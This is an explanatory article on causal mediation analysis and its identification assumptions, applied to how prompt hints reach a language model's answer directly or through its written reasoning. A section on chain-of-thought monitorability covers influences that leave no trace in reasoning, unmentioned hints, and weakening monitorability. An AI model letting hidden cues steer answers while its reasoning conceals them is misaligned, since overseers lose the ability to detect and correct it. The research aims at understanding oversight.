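# Mediation analysis and its identification assumptions, applied to the written reasoning of language models

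## What does mediation analysis ask of a model's written reasoning?

Mediation analysis is a method of causal inference for estimating how much of a cause's effect on an outcome passes through a variable between the two. For instance, an educational programme (the treatment, A) may raise students' exam scores (the outcome, Y) partly because students in the programme do more homework (the mediator, M). The gain that comes through the extra homework is the programme's indirect effect, and the gain that comes by any other route is its direct effect. Researchers have recently begun to apply the same analysis to large language models, which often write out their reasoning before they answer. The treatment is then a feature of the prompt, the mediator is the reasoning and the outcome is the answer.

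Pearl (2014), in *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation*, uses the homework example to show how social scientists long calculated mediation effects by treating every relation as linear. If the programme adds α hours of homework, each hour adds γ points and the programme adds β points by itself, then the indirect effect is αγ, the direct effect is β and the total is β + αγ. This works only when an hour of homework adds as many points inside the programme as outside it. Otherwise, treatment and mediator interact, and "the part that goes through the mediator" no longer has one obvious meaning. Robins and Greenland (1992) and Pearl (2001) gave definitions that cover such cases.

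### A drug, a headache and some aspirin

Pearl introduces the definitions with a medical example in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013, originally from 2001). A drug acts against a disease but gives some patients headaches. These patients tend to take aspirin, which may itself affect the disease or may strengthen or weaken the drug's effect. The treatment is the drug, the mediator is aspirin intake, and the outcome is recovery. The headache needs no symbol of its own because it only explains why the drug changes aspirin intake.

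In this case, different people need to know different effects. A health authority that wants to know how much good the drug does, given how patients now use aspirin, needs the total effect. A doctor deciding whether to recommend aspirin during the treatment needs the effect of the drug at a fixed dose of aspirin. The manufacturer may want to remove the drug's side effect and know whether the drug would still work. It needs the effect of the drug when each patient takes the amount of aspirin he or she would have taken without the drug. A fixed dose would not answer the manufacturer's question, because people take aspirin for many reasons and would go on taking it in varying amounts.

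These numbers can differ even for one person. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin if and only if he takes the drug, and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. The drug helps him at a fixed dose of aspirin, but without the headache he takes no aspirin and the drug does nothing.

### A hint and the reasoning that follows it

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step, the model uses the prompt and all the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, then samples one and adds it to the text. It writes its reasoning this way and then its answer, so its input when it writes the answer includes both the original prompt and the reasoning. Anything in the prompt can therefore influence the answer indirectly, by changing the reasoning, which then changes the answer, or directly, without going through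 the reasoning.

Researchers often study a model's written reasoning by adding a hint to a question. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, first had a model reason through a multiple-choice question without a hint and recorded its answer. They then picked one of the other options at random and suggested it in a sentence before the question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C." The model reasoned and answered again. Because it had not chosen C the first time, a switch to C is evidence that the hint changed its answer. They also tried hints that look less like advice. One gave the suggested answer in XML metadata, and another used black squares to mark it in the question and to mark the answers in a few solved examples before the question.

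In the notation of mediation analysis, A is 1 when the prompt contains the hint and 0 when it does not, M is the reasoning text, and Y is 1 when the model chooses the hinted option and 0 otherwise. The average of Y is the probability of the hinted answer. M is unusual compared with mediators in medicine, such as the number of aspirin tablets a patient takes, because a reasoning text can run to thousands of words and two samples from the same prompt will seldom match.

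### Four effects

The definitions use potential outcomes, the values a variable would take under stated settings. M(a) is the reasoning the model would write under prompt a, so M(1) is its reasoning from the question with the hint and M(0) is its reasoning from the plain question. Y(a, m) is the outcome under prompt a when the text m precedes the answer. Combining these gives outcomes such as Y(1, M(0)), where the prompt contains the hint but the reasoning is what the model would have written without it. In the formulas below, E is the average over patients, or over questions and repeated samples.

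| Effect | Formula | Drug and aspirin | Hint and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effect | E[Y(1, M(1))] − E[Y(0, M(0))] | Change in recovery when patients take the drug and whatever aspirin they then want | Change in hinted answers when the prompt contains the hint and the model reasons and answers as usual |
| Controlled direct effect at m | E[Y(1, m)] − E[Y(0, m)] | Change in recovery due to the drug when every patient takes the same dose m | Change in hinted answers due to the hint when the same text m always precedes the answer |
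| Natural direct effect | E[Y(1, M(0))] − E[Y(0, M(0))] | Change in recovery due to the drug when each patient takes the aspirin he or she would have taken without it | Change in hinted answers due to the hint when the reasoning is what the model would have written without it |
| Natural indirect effect | E[Y(0, M(1))] − E[Y(0, M(0))] | Change in recovery when nobody takes the drug but each patient takes the aspirin he or she would have taken with it | Change in hinted answers when the prompt has no hint but the reasoning is what the model would have written with one |

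Each value of m has its own controlled direct effect, and these effects can differ widely. Pearl (2011), in *The Mediation Formula*, gives illustrative figures for a drug that stimulates an enzyme in the blood. The drug raises the cure rate from 20% to 40% among patients without the enzyme and from 30% to 80% among patients with it, so the controlled direct effect is 0.20 without the enzyme and 0.50 with it. In this example, enzyme and recovery have no hidden common causes, and 40% of untreated patients have the enzyme. The natural direct effect is then the average of the two effects, weighted 60% and 40%, or 0.32.

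Fixing one value for everyone works better when the mediator is a dose than when it is a text. A paragraph of reasoning about soil erosion makes no sense under a question about grammar, and if the text ends by choosing option B, a hint may have very little effect. Natural effects let the reasoning vary with the question, and Zaman and Srivastava estimate these effects. For each question, they measure the probability that the model assigns to the hinted option. To get the direct effect, they add the hint to the prompt, keep the original reasoning and measure how far the probability moves. To get the indirect effect, they keep the original prompt and substitute the reasoning that the model wrote when given the hint. They were interested in reasoning that never mentions the hint. With the professor hint, the indirect effect differed from zero in all three of their smaller models and on all three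 sets of questions. The two effects were often similar in size. Where they differed, the model determined which was larger. The direct effect was larger for Gemma 3 4B on two of the question sets, and the indirect effect was larger for Llama 3 8B on two.

In medicine, nobody ever observes an outcome like Y(1, M(0)). Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010) stress in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects* that we never observe the mediator value a person given one treatment would have had under the other. Natural effects are still well defined, but computing them from data requires assumptions, some of which even a randomised trial does not guarantee.

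### Why there is no controlled indirect effect

The table has a controlled direct effect but no controlled indirect effect, because no variable can be held constant to block the direct route while leaving the indirect one open. An experimenter can isolate the direct effect by holding the mediator constant, so that any change the treatment causes in the outcome must come by the direct route. But holding the mediator constant blocks the indirect route, and holding the treatment constant blocks both, since a treatment that never varies cannot change the mediator either. The natural indirect effect avoids this problem by using two values of the treatment at once, A = 0 for the outcome and A = 1 for the mediator.

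An experimenter can fix the prompt, swap one reasoning text for another, and measure the difference Y(a, m) − Y(a, m′). Imai and colleagues treat this as a controlled effect of the mediator and distinguish it from mediation. It measures how strongly the answer depends on the text, but not any effect of the hint. If replacing a model's reasoning with nonsense makes its answers much worse, the answers evidently depend on the reasoning. But the hint may never have altered that reasoning, in which case its indirect effect is zero.

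Pearl illustrates the indirect effect with a hiring example. If the law forbids employers to ask about an applicant's gender, and nothing else reveals it, any remaining gender difference in hiring must come through qualifications. The rule blocks the direct effect by withholding information from the employer, without setting any variable to a constant. The equivalent for a language model is to keep the hint in the prompt while the model reasons and delete it just before the model answers. The natural direct effect corresponds to the reverse, adding the hint only after the reasoning is complete.

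### One effect, two shares

An invented example shows how interaction affects these numbers. Suppose the probabilities of the hinted answer in the four possible combinations are as follows.

| | Reasoning written without the hint | Reasoning written with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| No hint in the prompt | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Hint in the prompt | 0.30 | 0.90 |

The total effect is 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80. With no hint anywhere as the baseline, the natural direct effect is 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 and the natural indirect effect is 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30. These sum to 0.50, leaving 0.30 of the total effect unexplained.

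The missing 0.30 appears only when the hint is in the prompt and has also shaped the reasoning. Perhaps the reasoning raises doubts about the model's first choice and the professor's opinion then decides the answer, though neither would have much effect alone. In VanderWeele's four-way decomposition, this part is the mediated interaction. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* gives it as Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)) + Y(0, M(0)), here 0.90 − 0.40 − 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.30.

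One can also measure the indirect effect with the hint already in the prompt. Switching from plain to hinted reasoning then raises the probability from 0.30 to 0.90, an indirect effect of 0.60. Adding the direct effect of 0.20 gives the total effect of 0.80. Imai and colleagues state the general rule that the total effect equals the indirect effect under one treatment condition plus the direct effect under the other. The opposite pairing also gives 0.80, since the indirect effect without the hint is 0.30 and the direct effect with hinted reasoning is 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50. Robins calls effects that exclude the interaction "pure" and effects that include it "total". Pearl gets the same sum by subtracting the indirect effect of the reverse change from the natural direct effect. Switching from hinted back to plain reasoning while the hint stays in the prompt changes the probability by −0.60, and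 0.20 − (−0.60) = 0.80.

The share of the hint's effect that goes through the reasoning is 0.30/0.80, or 37.5%, by one count and 0.60/0.80, or 75%, by the other. Both figures are correct, but in Pearl's account they measure different things. The 37.5% is the share for which mediation is sufficient, meaning the part of the effect that would remain if the hint could reach the answer only through the reasoning. The 75% is the share for which mediation is necessary, meaning the part that would disappear if the reasoning stopped responding to the hint. In Pearl's enzyme example, the drug raises the proportion of patients with the enzyme from 40% to 75%, and its total effect on the cure rate is 0.46. About 30% of that effect depends on the enzyme, but the enzyme alone would produce less than 8% of it. Pearl concludes that the enzyme works more as a catalyst for the drug than as a cure, and that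 a different way of stimulating it would probably do patients little good.

Which share to report depends on the intended intervention. Making the model reason as though the hint were absent would lower the probability from 0.90 to 0.30, while deleting the hint before the answer would lower it to 0.40. These reductions, 0.60 and 0.50, add up to more than the whole effect because each intervention removes the interaction.

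If the last cell of the table were 0.60 instead of 0.90, there would be no interaction. The total effect would be 0.50, and the indirect effect would be 0.30 by either count, a share of 60%. If instead the last cell stayed at 0.90 and the hinted answer had a probability of 0.10 in every other cell, both natural effects from the no-hint corner would be zero, while the total effect would still be 0.80. The indirect share would then be 0% or 100%, depending on the count used. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* describes a medical parallel from Pearl and Mackenzie, in which a drug activates a protein in the body and can fight the disease only together with that protein.

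Shares also stop making sense when the two routes have opposite effects. In a classic example from Pearl, a birth-control pill is suspected of causing thrombosis, but it also prevents pregnancies, which encourage thrombosis. Its total effect may therefore look small even if each route is strong. Something similar can happen with hints. In one larger model, Qwen-3-32B, Zaman and Srivastava found a negative indirect effect for the metadata hint, meaning that the reasoning that followed the hint made the hinted answer less likely.

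### What an overseer can learn from the reasoning

The split between the two routes matters in practice because people now read reasoning to supervise AI systems. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's monitorability as the degree to which an observer can tell, from its actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that the monitor is now commonly a second language model, which reviews an agent's actions, its reasoning or both. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) calls monitorability a core pillar of the company's safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe, and says the company has so far relied in part on reading the reasoning. In *Chain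 of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues (2025) point out that when a system reasons in human language, an overseer can look there for an intent to misbehave. They also warn that some misbehaviour will go undetected and that the opportunity may be fragile.

The hint in the running example stands in for anything in a prompt that should not sway the model, such as a leaked answer key or an instruction planted in a document by an attacker. If the hint affects the answer only by the direct route, the model writes the same reasoning it would have written without the hint, and even a perfect reader will find no trace of the influence there. If the influence runs through the reasoning, it changes the text, so there is at least something to find. Consistent with this, *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites a benchmark, MonitorBench, in which monitorability was lower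 when a planted answer cue acted mainly on the final response than when an added condition shaped the reasoning leading to it.

A monitor may still miss an influence on the answer that is present. The indirect effects that Zaman and Srivastava measured came from reasoning that did not mention the hint. Whether such reasoning is faithful, meaning that it agrees with the process that produced the answer, is a separate dispute. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, found that causal influence and successful monitoring can each be shown without the other. In a study of hints from an authority, a monitor correctly told changed answers from unchanged ones, although seven analyses of the models' internal workings failed to isolate a compact mechanism. In a study of software vulnerabilities, the researchers found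 internal signals with a causal influence, but a monitor that had the reference answer did no better than always guessing the more common verdict.

The balance between the direct effect and the effect through the written reasoning may also be shifting. OpenAI reports that better base models and some architectural changes let a model work out more without written reasoning, and it expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable. The less a model needs the text, the larger the direct effect can be. Taylor and colleagues tested frontier models before their release and found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are already weakening, some faster than they had anticipated.

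## What must be assumed to split an effect into direct and indirect parts?

A randomised experiment estimates two of the averages that natural effects require, E[Y(1, M(1))] from the treated group and E[Y(0, M(0))] from the untreated group. Their difference is the total effect. To split that effect, researchers also need a mixed average such as E[Y(1, M(0))], which they have to infer from the outcomes they do observe. Identification means proving that the data and the stated assumptions together allow only one value for the effect.

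### From regression steps to sequential ignorability

For decades psychologists tested for mediation without stating most of their assumptions. *The Moderator-Mediator Variable Distinction in Social Psychological Research* (Baron and Kenny, 1986) recommended fitting three regressions: the mediator on the treatment, the outcome on the treatment, and the outcome on both. To establish mediation, the treatment must affect the mediator in the first regression and the outcome in the second, and the mediator must affect the outcome in the third. The treatment's coefficient should also be smaller in the third regression than in the second, and if it falls to zero, the mediation is "perfect". The indirect effect is the treatment's coefficient in the first regression multiplied by the mediator's coefficient in the third.

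Baron and Kenny noted that this use of regression assumes that the mediator is measured without error and that the outcome does not cause the mediator. When all the coefficients are positive, measurement error tends to make the mediator's effect look smaller than it is and the direct effect look larger. Neither assumption rules out a common cause of mediator and outcome. Imai and colleagues report that Baron and Kenny's article had more than 17,000 citations on Google Scholar by 2010. They add that psychologists extended the method in many ways but paid little attention to when its estimates have a causal meaning. They also show that the step that tests for a total effect is unnecessary. A treatment can have an indirect effect without a total effect if the direct effect cancels it, as could happen with the birth-control pill and thrombosis.

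The epidemiologists Robins and Greenland showed in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* (1992) that adjusting for the mediator, then the most common way to estimate a direct effect, can give a biased answer. They also proved that randomising only the treatment cannot separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions, even in a crossover trial, where every participant receives both treatments in turn. In 2001 Pearl gave conditions under which data identify the natural effects. In 2010 Imai and colleagues restated these conditions as sequential ignorability and proved that Baron and Kenny's product equals the indirect effect if sequential ignorability holds and the linear model is correct.

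### The assumptions in symbols and in words

In the table, C stands for covariates determined before the treatment, such as a patient's age or the question a hint is attached to. The sign ⊥ means "is statistically independent of". The conditions must hold for all treatment values a and a′ and all mediator values m used in the comparison.

| Assumption | In symbols | In words | Does randomising the treatment secure it? |
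|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment-outcome confounding | Y(a, m) ⊥ A given C | Treated and untreated people would do equally well if they all had the same treatment and mediator value | Yes |
| No treatment-mediator confounding | M(a) ⊥ A given C | Treated and untreated people would have the same spread of mediator values if they all had the same treatment | Yes |
| No mediator-outcome confounding | Y(a, m) ⊥ M given A = a and C | Among people with the same treatment, those with different mediator values would do equally well at the same value | No |
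| Cross-world independence | Y(a, m) ⊥ M(a′) given C | A person's mediator value under one treatment carries no information about how that person would do under the other treatment at a fixed mediator value | No |
| Consistency | M = M(a) if A = a; Y = Y(a, m) if A = a and M = m | The outcome depends on the mediator's value and not on how that value came about | No |
| Positivity | P(A = a given C) > 0; P(M = m given A = a and C) > 0 | Both treatments occur, and every mediator value in the comparison can occur under each of them | Only the part about the treatment |

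Randomisation guarantees the two conditions on the treatment because a coin toss has no causes in common with anything about the patient. The same holds when an experimenter decides at random which questions get a hint. But the experimenter does not set the mediator in either case. Patients decide for themselves how much aspirin to take, and whatever leads some to take more may also affect their recovery.

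Randomising the mediator as well as the treatment is enough for controlled direct effects, which Cinelli, Feller and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges in Statistics*, treat as ordinary effects of a joint treatment (A, M). It is not enough for natural effects, which rely on cross-world independence. Cinelli and colleagues point out that randomisation cannot enforce this assumption and no data can refute it. For example, assigning aspirin shows how a patient does at the assigned dose, but natural effects depend on the dose the patient would have chosen, which the assignment replaces.

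Consistency is a substantive assumption that links what researchers observe to the potential outcomes they write down. Imai and colleagues note that it fails if a mediator value that somebody assigns affects the outcome differently than the same value arising naturally from the treatment. Robins and Richardson (2010), in *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects*, add that one person's outcome must not depend on the treatments other people receive.

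Positivity matters because researchers can only learn how people do under treatment a at mediator value m if some people have that combination. Estimating E[Y(1, M(0))] for the hint requires that every reasoning text the model might write without the hint also be possible with it. This is easier to check for aspirin doses than for texts. Cinelli and colleagues list text among the complex mediators for which researchers still have to define the effects and state the assumptions.

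Sequential ignorability packs the four independence conditions into two statements:

{Y(a, m), M(a′)} ⊥ A | C

Y(a, m) ⊥ M(a′) | A = a′, C

Imai and colleagues paraphrase the second statement as saying that the mediator is effectively random once treatment and covariates are fixed, and they consider this easier to interpret than Pearl's condition. The paraphrase makes it easy to miss that the statement is a cross-world claim, because it must hold when a and a′ differ. Among untreated patients, for example, aspirin intake must be independent of how those patients would have done with the drug. Cross-world independence follows because treatment is independent of the pair Y(a, m) and M(a′) given the covariates, so the pair has the same joint distribution in the group with A = a′ as in everyone with the same covariates. If the two are independent in that group, they are also independent in everyone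 with those covariates. Imai and colleagues' assumption is equivalent to Pearl's when treatment is randomised given the covariates and the aim is to identify the indirect effect under both treatment conditions.

The covariates in these statements must also predate the treatment. Robins's version of sequential ignorability allows adjustment for common causes of the mediator and outcome that the treatment has changed. This makes the condition more believable, but identifying natural effects then requires a further assumption.

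A researcher may not need to assume cross-world independence in every direction. Xu, Sani and colleagues (2021) note in *Multiply Robust Causal Mediation Analysis with Continuous Treatments* that if the researcher fixes the reference treatment in advance, the condition need hold only for the mediator under that reference. If the treatment is a hint and the reference is the plain question, the only cross-world condition needed is Y(1, m) ⊥ M(0). This yields the direct effect with the mediator at its no-hint value and the indirect effect with the hint in the prompt, which add up to the total effect.

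### Deriving the mediation formula

The target is E[Y(a, M(a′))], with one treatment value for the outcome and possibly another for the mediator. The derivation is easiest to follow without covariates. It starts by sorting people according to the mediator value they would have under a′:

E[Y(a, M(a′))] = Σₘ E[Y(a, m) | M(a′) = m] · P(M(a′) = m)

Sorting people into groups and averaging over the groups uses only the rules of probability. Within the group where M(a′) = m, replacing Y(a, M(a′)) with Y(a, m) relies on the idea behind consistency, that only the mediator's value matters.

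= Σₘ E[Y(a, m)] · P(M(a′) = m)

This line uses **cross-world independence**. If M(a′) carries no information about Y(a, m), the average of Y(a, m) within each group equals its average over everyone.

= Σₘ E[Y(a, m) | A = a] · P(M(a′) = m | A = a′)

The first factor now refers only to people who received a, because there is **no treatment-outcome confounding**. The second refers only to people who received a′, because there is **no treatment-mediator confounding**. Positivity guarantees that both groups contain someone.

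= Σₘ E[Y(a, m) | A = a, M = m] · P(M(a′) = m | A = a′)

If there is **no mediator-outcome confounding**, the people who received a and happened to have mediator value m can represent everyone who received a. **Positivity** is the assumption that such people exist.

= Σₘ E[Y | A = a, M = m] · P(M = m | A = a′)

**Consistency** replaces the potential outcomes with the observed variables, since everyone in the first factor has A = a and M = m and everyone in the second has A = a′. In shorter notation:

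**E[Y(a, M(a′))] = Σₘ E[Y | a, m] p(m | a′)**

This is the mediation formula, which combines the outcomes of people who had treatment a with the mediator distribution of people who had treatment a′. With covariates, the same steps apply among people who share a covariate value c, and averaging over c gives Σ꜀ Σₘ E[Y | a, m, c] p(m | a′, c) p(c).

The natural direct effect of 0.32 in Pearl's enzyme example comes from this formula. For the natural indirect effect, the formula uses the cure rates among untreated patients (20% without the enzyme and 30% with it) and the share of treated patients who have the enzyme (75%). It gives E[Y(0, M(1))] = 0.20 × 0.25 + 0.30 × 0.75 = 0.275. Subtracting the overall cure rate among untreated patients, 0.24, gives a natural indirect effect of 0.035.

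After the cross-world step, experiments can measure each factor in the derivation. Randomising both treatment and mediator gives E[Y(a, m)], and randomising the treatment alone gives P(M(a′) = m). Neither experiment shows whether people with a certain mediator value under a′ are the ones who would do well or badly under a. Steen and Vansteelandt (2018), in *Graphical models for mediation analysis*, describe cross-world independence as the missing link needed to combine the two results.

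### When the product of coefficients is right

Baron and Kenny's product follows from the mediation formula if the relations are linear and treatment and mediator do not interact. Take the educational programme again. Let μ be the average hours of homework outside the programme and ν a constant:

E[M | a] = μ + αa

E[Y | a, m] = ν + βa + γm

Since the outcome is linear in m, only the average of the mediator matters, and the formula becomes

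E[Y(a, M(a′))] = ν + βa + γ(μ + αa′)

Changing a from 0 to 1 while a′ stays fixed adds β, the direct effect. Changing a′ from 0 to 1 while a stays fixed adds αγ, the indirect effect. Both amounts are the same whether the fixed value is 0 or 1, so there is only one direct effect and one indirect effect, and they add up to the total effect.

Now suppose an hour of homework adds κ more points inside the programme than outside it, so that E[Y | a, m] = ν + βa + γm + κam. The indirect effect is then αγ outside the programme and α(γ + κ) inside it. The direct effect is β + κμ if homework is held at the amount students would do without the programme, and β + κ(μ + α) if it is held at the amount they would do with it. For example, suppose students do 4 hours without the programme and 6 with it (μ = 4, α = 2), an hour adds 3 points outside the programme and 4 inside it (γ = 3, κ = 1), and β = 5. The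 indirect effect is then 6 or 8 points, and the direct effect is 9 or 11. The two values of each effect differ by 2 points, which is the mediated interaction, ακ.

A linear model without interaction removes the cross-world problem. If the programme adds β points for each student at every amount of homework, it adds β at whatever amount the student would have done without it, so we don't need to know how M(0) relates to Y(1, m). This helps explain why the problem went unnoticed for so long. Steen and Vansteelandt write that researchers' reliance on strict parametric models obscured it. Confounding remains a problem in any linear model. If something unmeasured raises both homework and exam scores, the estimate of γ is wrong and so is the product.

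Cross-world independence is therefore sufficient but not necessary, as Andrews and Didelez (2020) stress in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*. They trace one alternative to Robins and Greenland. If each person's difference Y(1, m) − Y(0, m) is the same at every m, the natural effects can be identified without any cross-world assumption, even if the difference varies from person to person. Imai and colleagues quote a description of this strong condition as "very restrictive and unrealistic", and it would fail in the previous section's hint example, where the hint and the reasoning reinforced each other.

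### Observing the same person twice

An invented trial shows why ordinary data cannot settle how an effect splits into direct and indirect parts. Half of the patients would take aspirin if untreated. The drug makes aspirin use random, so half of the treated patients take it regardless of their habits, which nobody has recorded. No untreated patient recovers. Half of the treated patients recover, and the rate is the same among those who take aspirin and those who don't.

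Three different drugs would produce these data. The first works in a random half of patients, whatever aspirin they take. The second works only in patients who take the same amount of aspirin as they would have taken untreated, and the third only in patients who take a different amount. If each treated patient took the amount of aspirin they would have taken without the drug, half would recover with the first drug, all with the second and none with the third, so the natural direct effects are 0.5, 1 and 0. Randomly assigning the aspirin would not distinguish the drugs, because each would still cure half of the treated patients at either dose.

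To tell the drugs apart, a researcher would need to observe a patient's outcome under treatment and also know M(0) for that same patient. Pearl, following Robins and Greenland, explains that two separate groups cannot provide this, because the only sure way to learn what an untreated patient would take if treated is to treat that patient, who can then no longer serve as an untreated one. Robins and Richardson describe how Y(1, M(0)) could be observed directly. The researcher would have to withhold the treatment and record the mediator, return the person to their original state, then give the treatment, set the mediator to the recorded value and observe the outcome.

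Returning to the earlier state is usually impossible. If the outcome is death, there is no second round, and when there is one, effects of the first treatment may last into it. Andrews and Didelez describe the requirement as a "crossover trial without carryover effects". Even without carryover, an ordinary crossover trial is not enough, because it shows each treatment only with the mediator value that treatment produces. The researcher must also set the mediator in the second round. Josephy, Vansteelandt and colleagues (2015), in *Within-Subject Mediation Analysis in AB/BA Crossover Designs*, worked out what further assumptions allow crossover trials to identify direct and indirect effects when the treatment's effect is reversible.

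A language model with fixed weights can start each run from the same state. Zaman and Srivastava relied on this when they measured the direct effect of a hint.

### Two causal models behind one diagram

Researchers often justify their assumptions by drawing a diagram with arrows from A to M, from M to Y and from A to Y. Andrews and Didelez point out that even if the diagram shows no confounder pointing to both M and Y, it can represent two causal models, and only one of them implies cross-world independence.

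In Pearl's structural model, each variable is a function of its direct causes and an error term, which stands for everything else that affects it:

A = f_A(ε_A)

M = f_M(A, ε_M)

Y = f_Y(A, M, ε_Y)

In the model, the error terms are independent of one another. Replacing a variable with a constant and leaving the rest alone gives a potential outcome, so M(a′) = f_M(a′, ε_M) and Y(a, m) = f_Y(a, m, ε_Y). Because a, a′ and m are constants, M(a′) varies only with ε_M, and Y(a, m) varies only with ε_Y. These errors are independent, so the model implies cross-world independence, meaning that M(a′) and Y(a, m) are independent even when a and a′ differ.

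Robins's 1986 model, the "finest fully randomized causally interpretable structured tree graph", assumes less than the structural model. It implies that Y(1, m) is independent of M(1) among the treated and that Y(0, m) is independent of M(0) among the untreated. Researchers call it a single-world model because each statement uses only one treatment value. It implies nothing about whether Y(1, m) is independent of M(0). An experiment could in principle check every independence that the single-world model requires, according to Steen and Vansteelandt, but the structural model adds some that no experiment can check.

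All three invented drugs fit the single-world model, but only the one that works in a random half of patients fits the structural model with this diagram. With the other two, a patient's untreated aspirin habit affects both M(0) and Y(1, m), so the error terms are not independent. A defender of the structural model could reply that the habit is a common cause and belongs in the diagram. Robins and Richardson mention a philosophical position like this, that any dependence between the potential outcomes of different variables must come from common causes that the model should include.

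Critics such as the statistician Philip Dawid object that a theory is not scientific if it gives a number for an effect that no experiment could check. Robins and Richardson lend this objection some support with a case in which the structural model gives the wrong natural direct effect but correctly predicts every experiment on treatment, mediator and outcome. A researcher who relied on the model would therefore never find the mistake. But Robins and Richardson do not accept a sharp line between testable and untestable effects, because many experiments that could test a causal claim in principle are unethical or impractical, and those that researchers do run also rest on untestable assumptions.

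Applying the mediation formula without a substitute for cross-world independence, such as the absence of interaction, in effect means relying on the structural model. Andrews and Didelez therefore want researchers to defend the cross-world assumption separately from the others. In addition to looking for a mediator-outcome confounder that the treatment has changed, which is commonly the only check, they would have researchers ask whether anything unmeasured affects the mediator under one treatment and the outcome under the other. This can happen even without confounding within either condition.

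## Why does randomising the treatment leave the mediator's effect unknown?

Randomising the treatment does not randomise the mediator, so an unmeasured variable may still affect both the mediator and the outcome. When it does, the standard regressions can give nonzero estimates of the direct and indirect effects even when the true effects are zero.

### Two false effects that cancel

Take the educational programme again, and suppose that neither the programme nor homework has any effect on exam scores. Students differ in diligence, U, which nobody has measured. Diligent students do more homework, and they also score higher because they listen in class. A random number decides how much of the programme each student gets. With every variable measured from its average, the model is

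M = A + U + e₁

Y = U + e₂

where A, U and the noise terms e₁ and e₂ are independent and each have a variance of 1. U and the noise terms follow normal distributions. Since neither A nor M appears in the equation for Y, the total, direct and indirect effects are all zero.

A researcher who has data on A, M and Y, but not on U, runs Baron and Kenny's three regressions. Regressing homework on the programme gives a coefficient of 1, and regressing scores on the programme gives 0. Both are correct, because A is random. The third regression, of scores on both the programme and homework, gives wrong estimates. Its coefficient for M depends on the part of M that A does not explain, which is U + e₁. This part has a variance of 2 and a covariance of 1 with Y, because U is the only term they share, so the coefficient is 1/2. The estimated indirect effect is then 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, and the estimated direct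 effect is −0.5, because the two must add up to the total effect of zero.

The researcher would conclude that the programme raises scores through homework and lowers them in some other way. A larger sample would only make these two false estimates more precise. Adding U to the regression would bring both coefficients to zero.

The example so far fails Baron and Kenny's test for a total effect, but a small change makes it pass all their tests. Suppose the programme has a direct effect of 0.5, so that Y = 0.5A + U + e₂, and homework still has no effect. The total effect is now 0.5. In the third regression, the coefficient of M is still 0.5 and the coefficient of A is now zero. Baron and Kenny would call this "perfect" mediation, although the whole effect is direct.

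Randomisation gives the right total effect, so in this model whatever the confounder adds to the estimated indirect effect, it subtracts from the estimated direct effect. If diligence increased homework but lowered scores, the false indirect effect would be negative and the false direct effect positive. If the programme did not change homework at all, both errors would vanish.

### Why holding the mediator fixed lets the confounder in

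Across all students, diligence has nothing to do with the programme. Among students who do the same amount of homework, it does. Consider two students who both have M = 2, one with A = 1 and the other with A = 0. The programme accounts for one unit of the first student's homework, so diligence and noise together account for the other one. For the second student, they account for both. Diligence and noise vary equally, so on average each supplies half, and the expected diligence is 0.5 for the first student and 1 for the second. In general,

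E[U | A, M] = (M − A)/2

Among students who do the same amount of homework, those who had more of the programme are therefore less diligent on average, so they score lower. This gap of 0.5 per unit of A is the false direct effect.

On a causal diagram, the path from the programme to the scores through diligence is A → M ← U → Y. Two arrows meet at M, which makes M a collider on this path. Such a path transmits no association unless the researcher holds the collider fixed, by adjusting for it or by looking only at people who share one value of it. Isolating the direct effect requires adjusting for M, but doing so associates the randomised treatment with every other cause of M.

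### The birth-weight paradox

Epidemiologists met the same problem in data on newborns. Babies whose mothers smoke weigh less on average and are more likely to die in their first year. Yet among babies with low birth weight, those whose mothers smoke are less likely to die than those whose mothers do not. Some researchers took this as a sign that smoking did not harm small babies, or even that it protected them.

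*The Birth Weight "Paradox" Uncovered?* (Hernández-Díaz, Schisterman and Hernán, 2006) uses causal diagrams to show how the pattern could arise even if smoking protected nobody. Smoking is one cause of low birth weight, and others, such as birth defects, are far more dangerous. If a small baby's mother does not smoke, one of the other causes is more likely to be responsible.

This can reverse a comparison, as an invented example shows. Suppose 1% of babies have a defect, whether or not the mother smokes. All of these babies are small, and 20% of them die. Among babies without a defect, smoking makes low weight more common and raises the death rate from 0.5% to 1%. Weight itself has no effect on survival.

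| | Mothers who do not smoke | Mothers who smoke |
|---|---|---|
| Babies | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Small babies with a defect | 100, of whom 20 die | 100, of whom 20 die |
| Small babies without a defect | 400, of whom 2 die | 900, of whom 9 die |
| Death rate among small babies | 4.4% | 2.9% |
| Death rate among other babies | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Death rate among all babies | 0.7% | 1.2% |

Smoking harms babies or makes no difference to them, but among small babies, those whose mothers smoke appear to do better. Randomly assigning mothers to smoke would not have helped, because it would make defects equally common in the two groups, and in the table they already are.

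### Two newscasts about a Ku Klux Klan rally

A 1997 experiment in political psychology illustrates the problem. Nelson, Clawson and Oxley studied how framing, the way news media present an issue, affects political tolerance. They randomly assigned 136 students to watch one of two local newscasts, which were identical except for the last story, about a Ku Klux Klan rally in Ohio. One presented the rally as a matter of free speech, and the other as a disruption of public order that could turn violent. The students then rated their tolerance for Klan speeches and rallies on seven-point scales. The hypothesis was that the frame changes tolerance by changing how much importance people attach to free speech and public order.

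Imai and colleagues reanalysed the data, counting the public-order frame as the treatment.

| Average rating | Free-speech frame (67 students) | Public-order frame (69 students) | Difference (standard error) |
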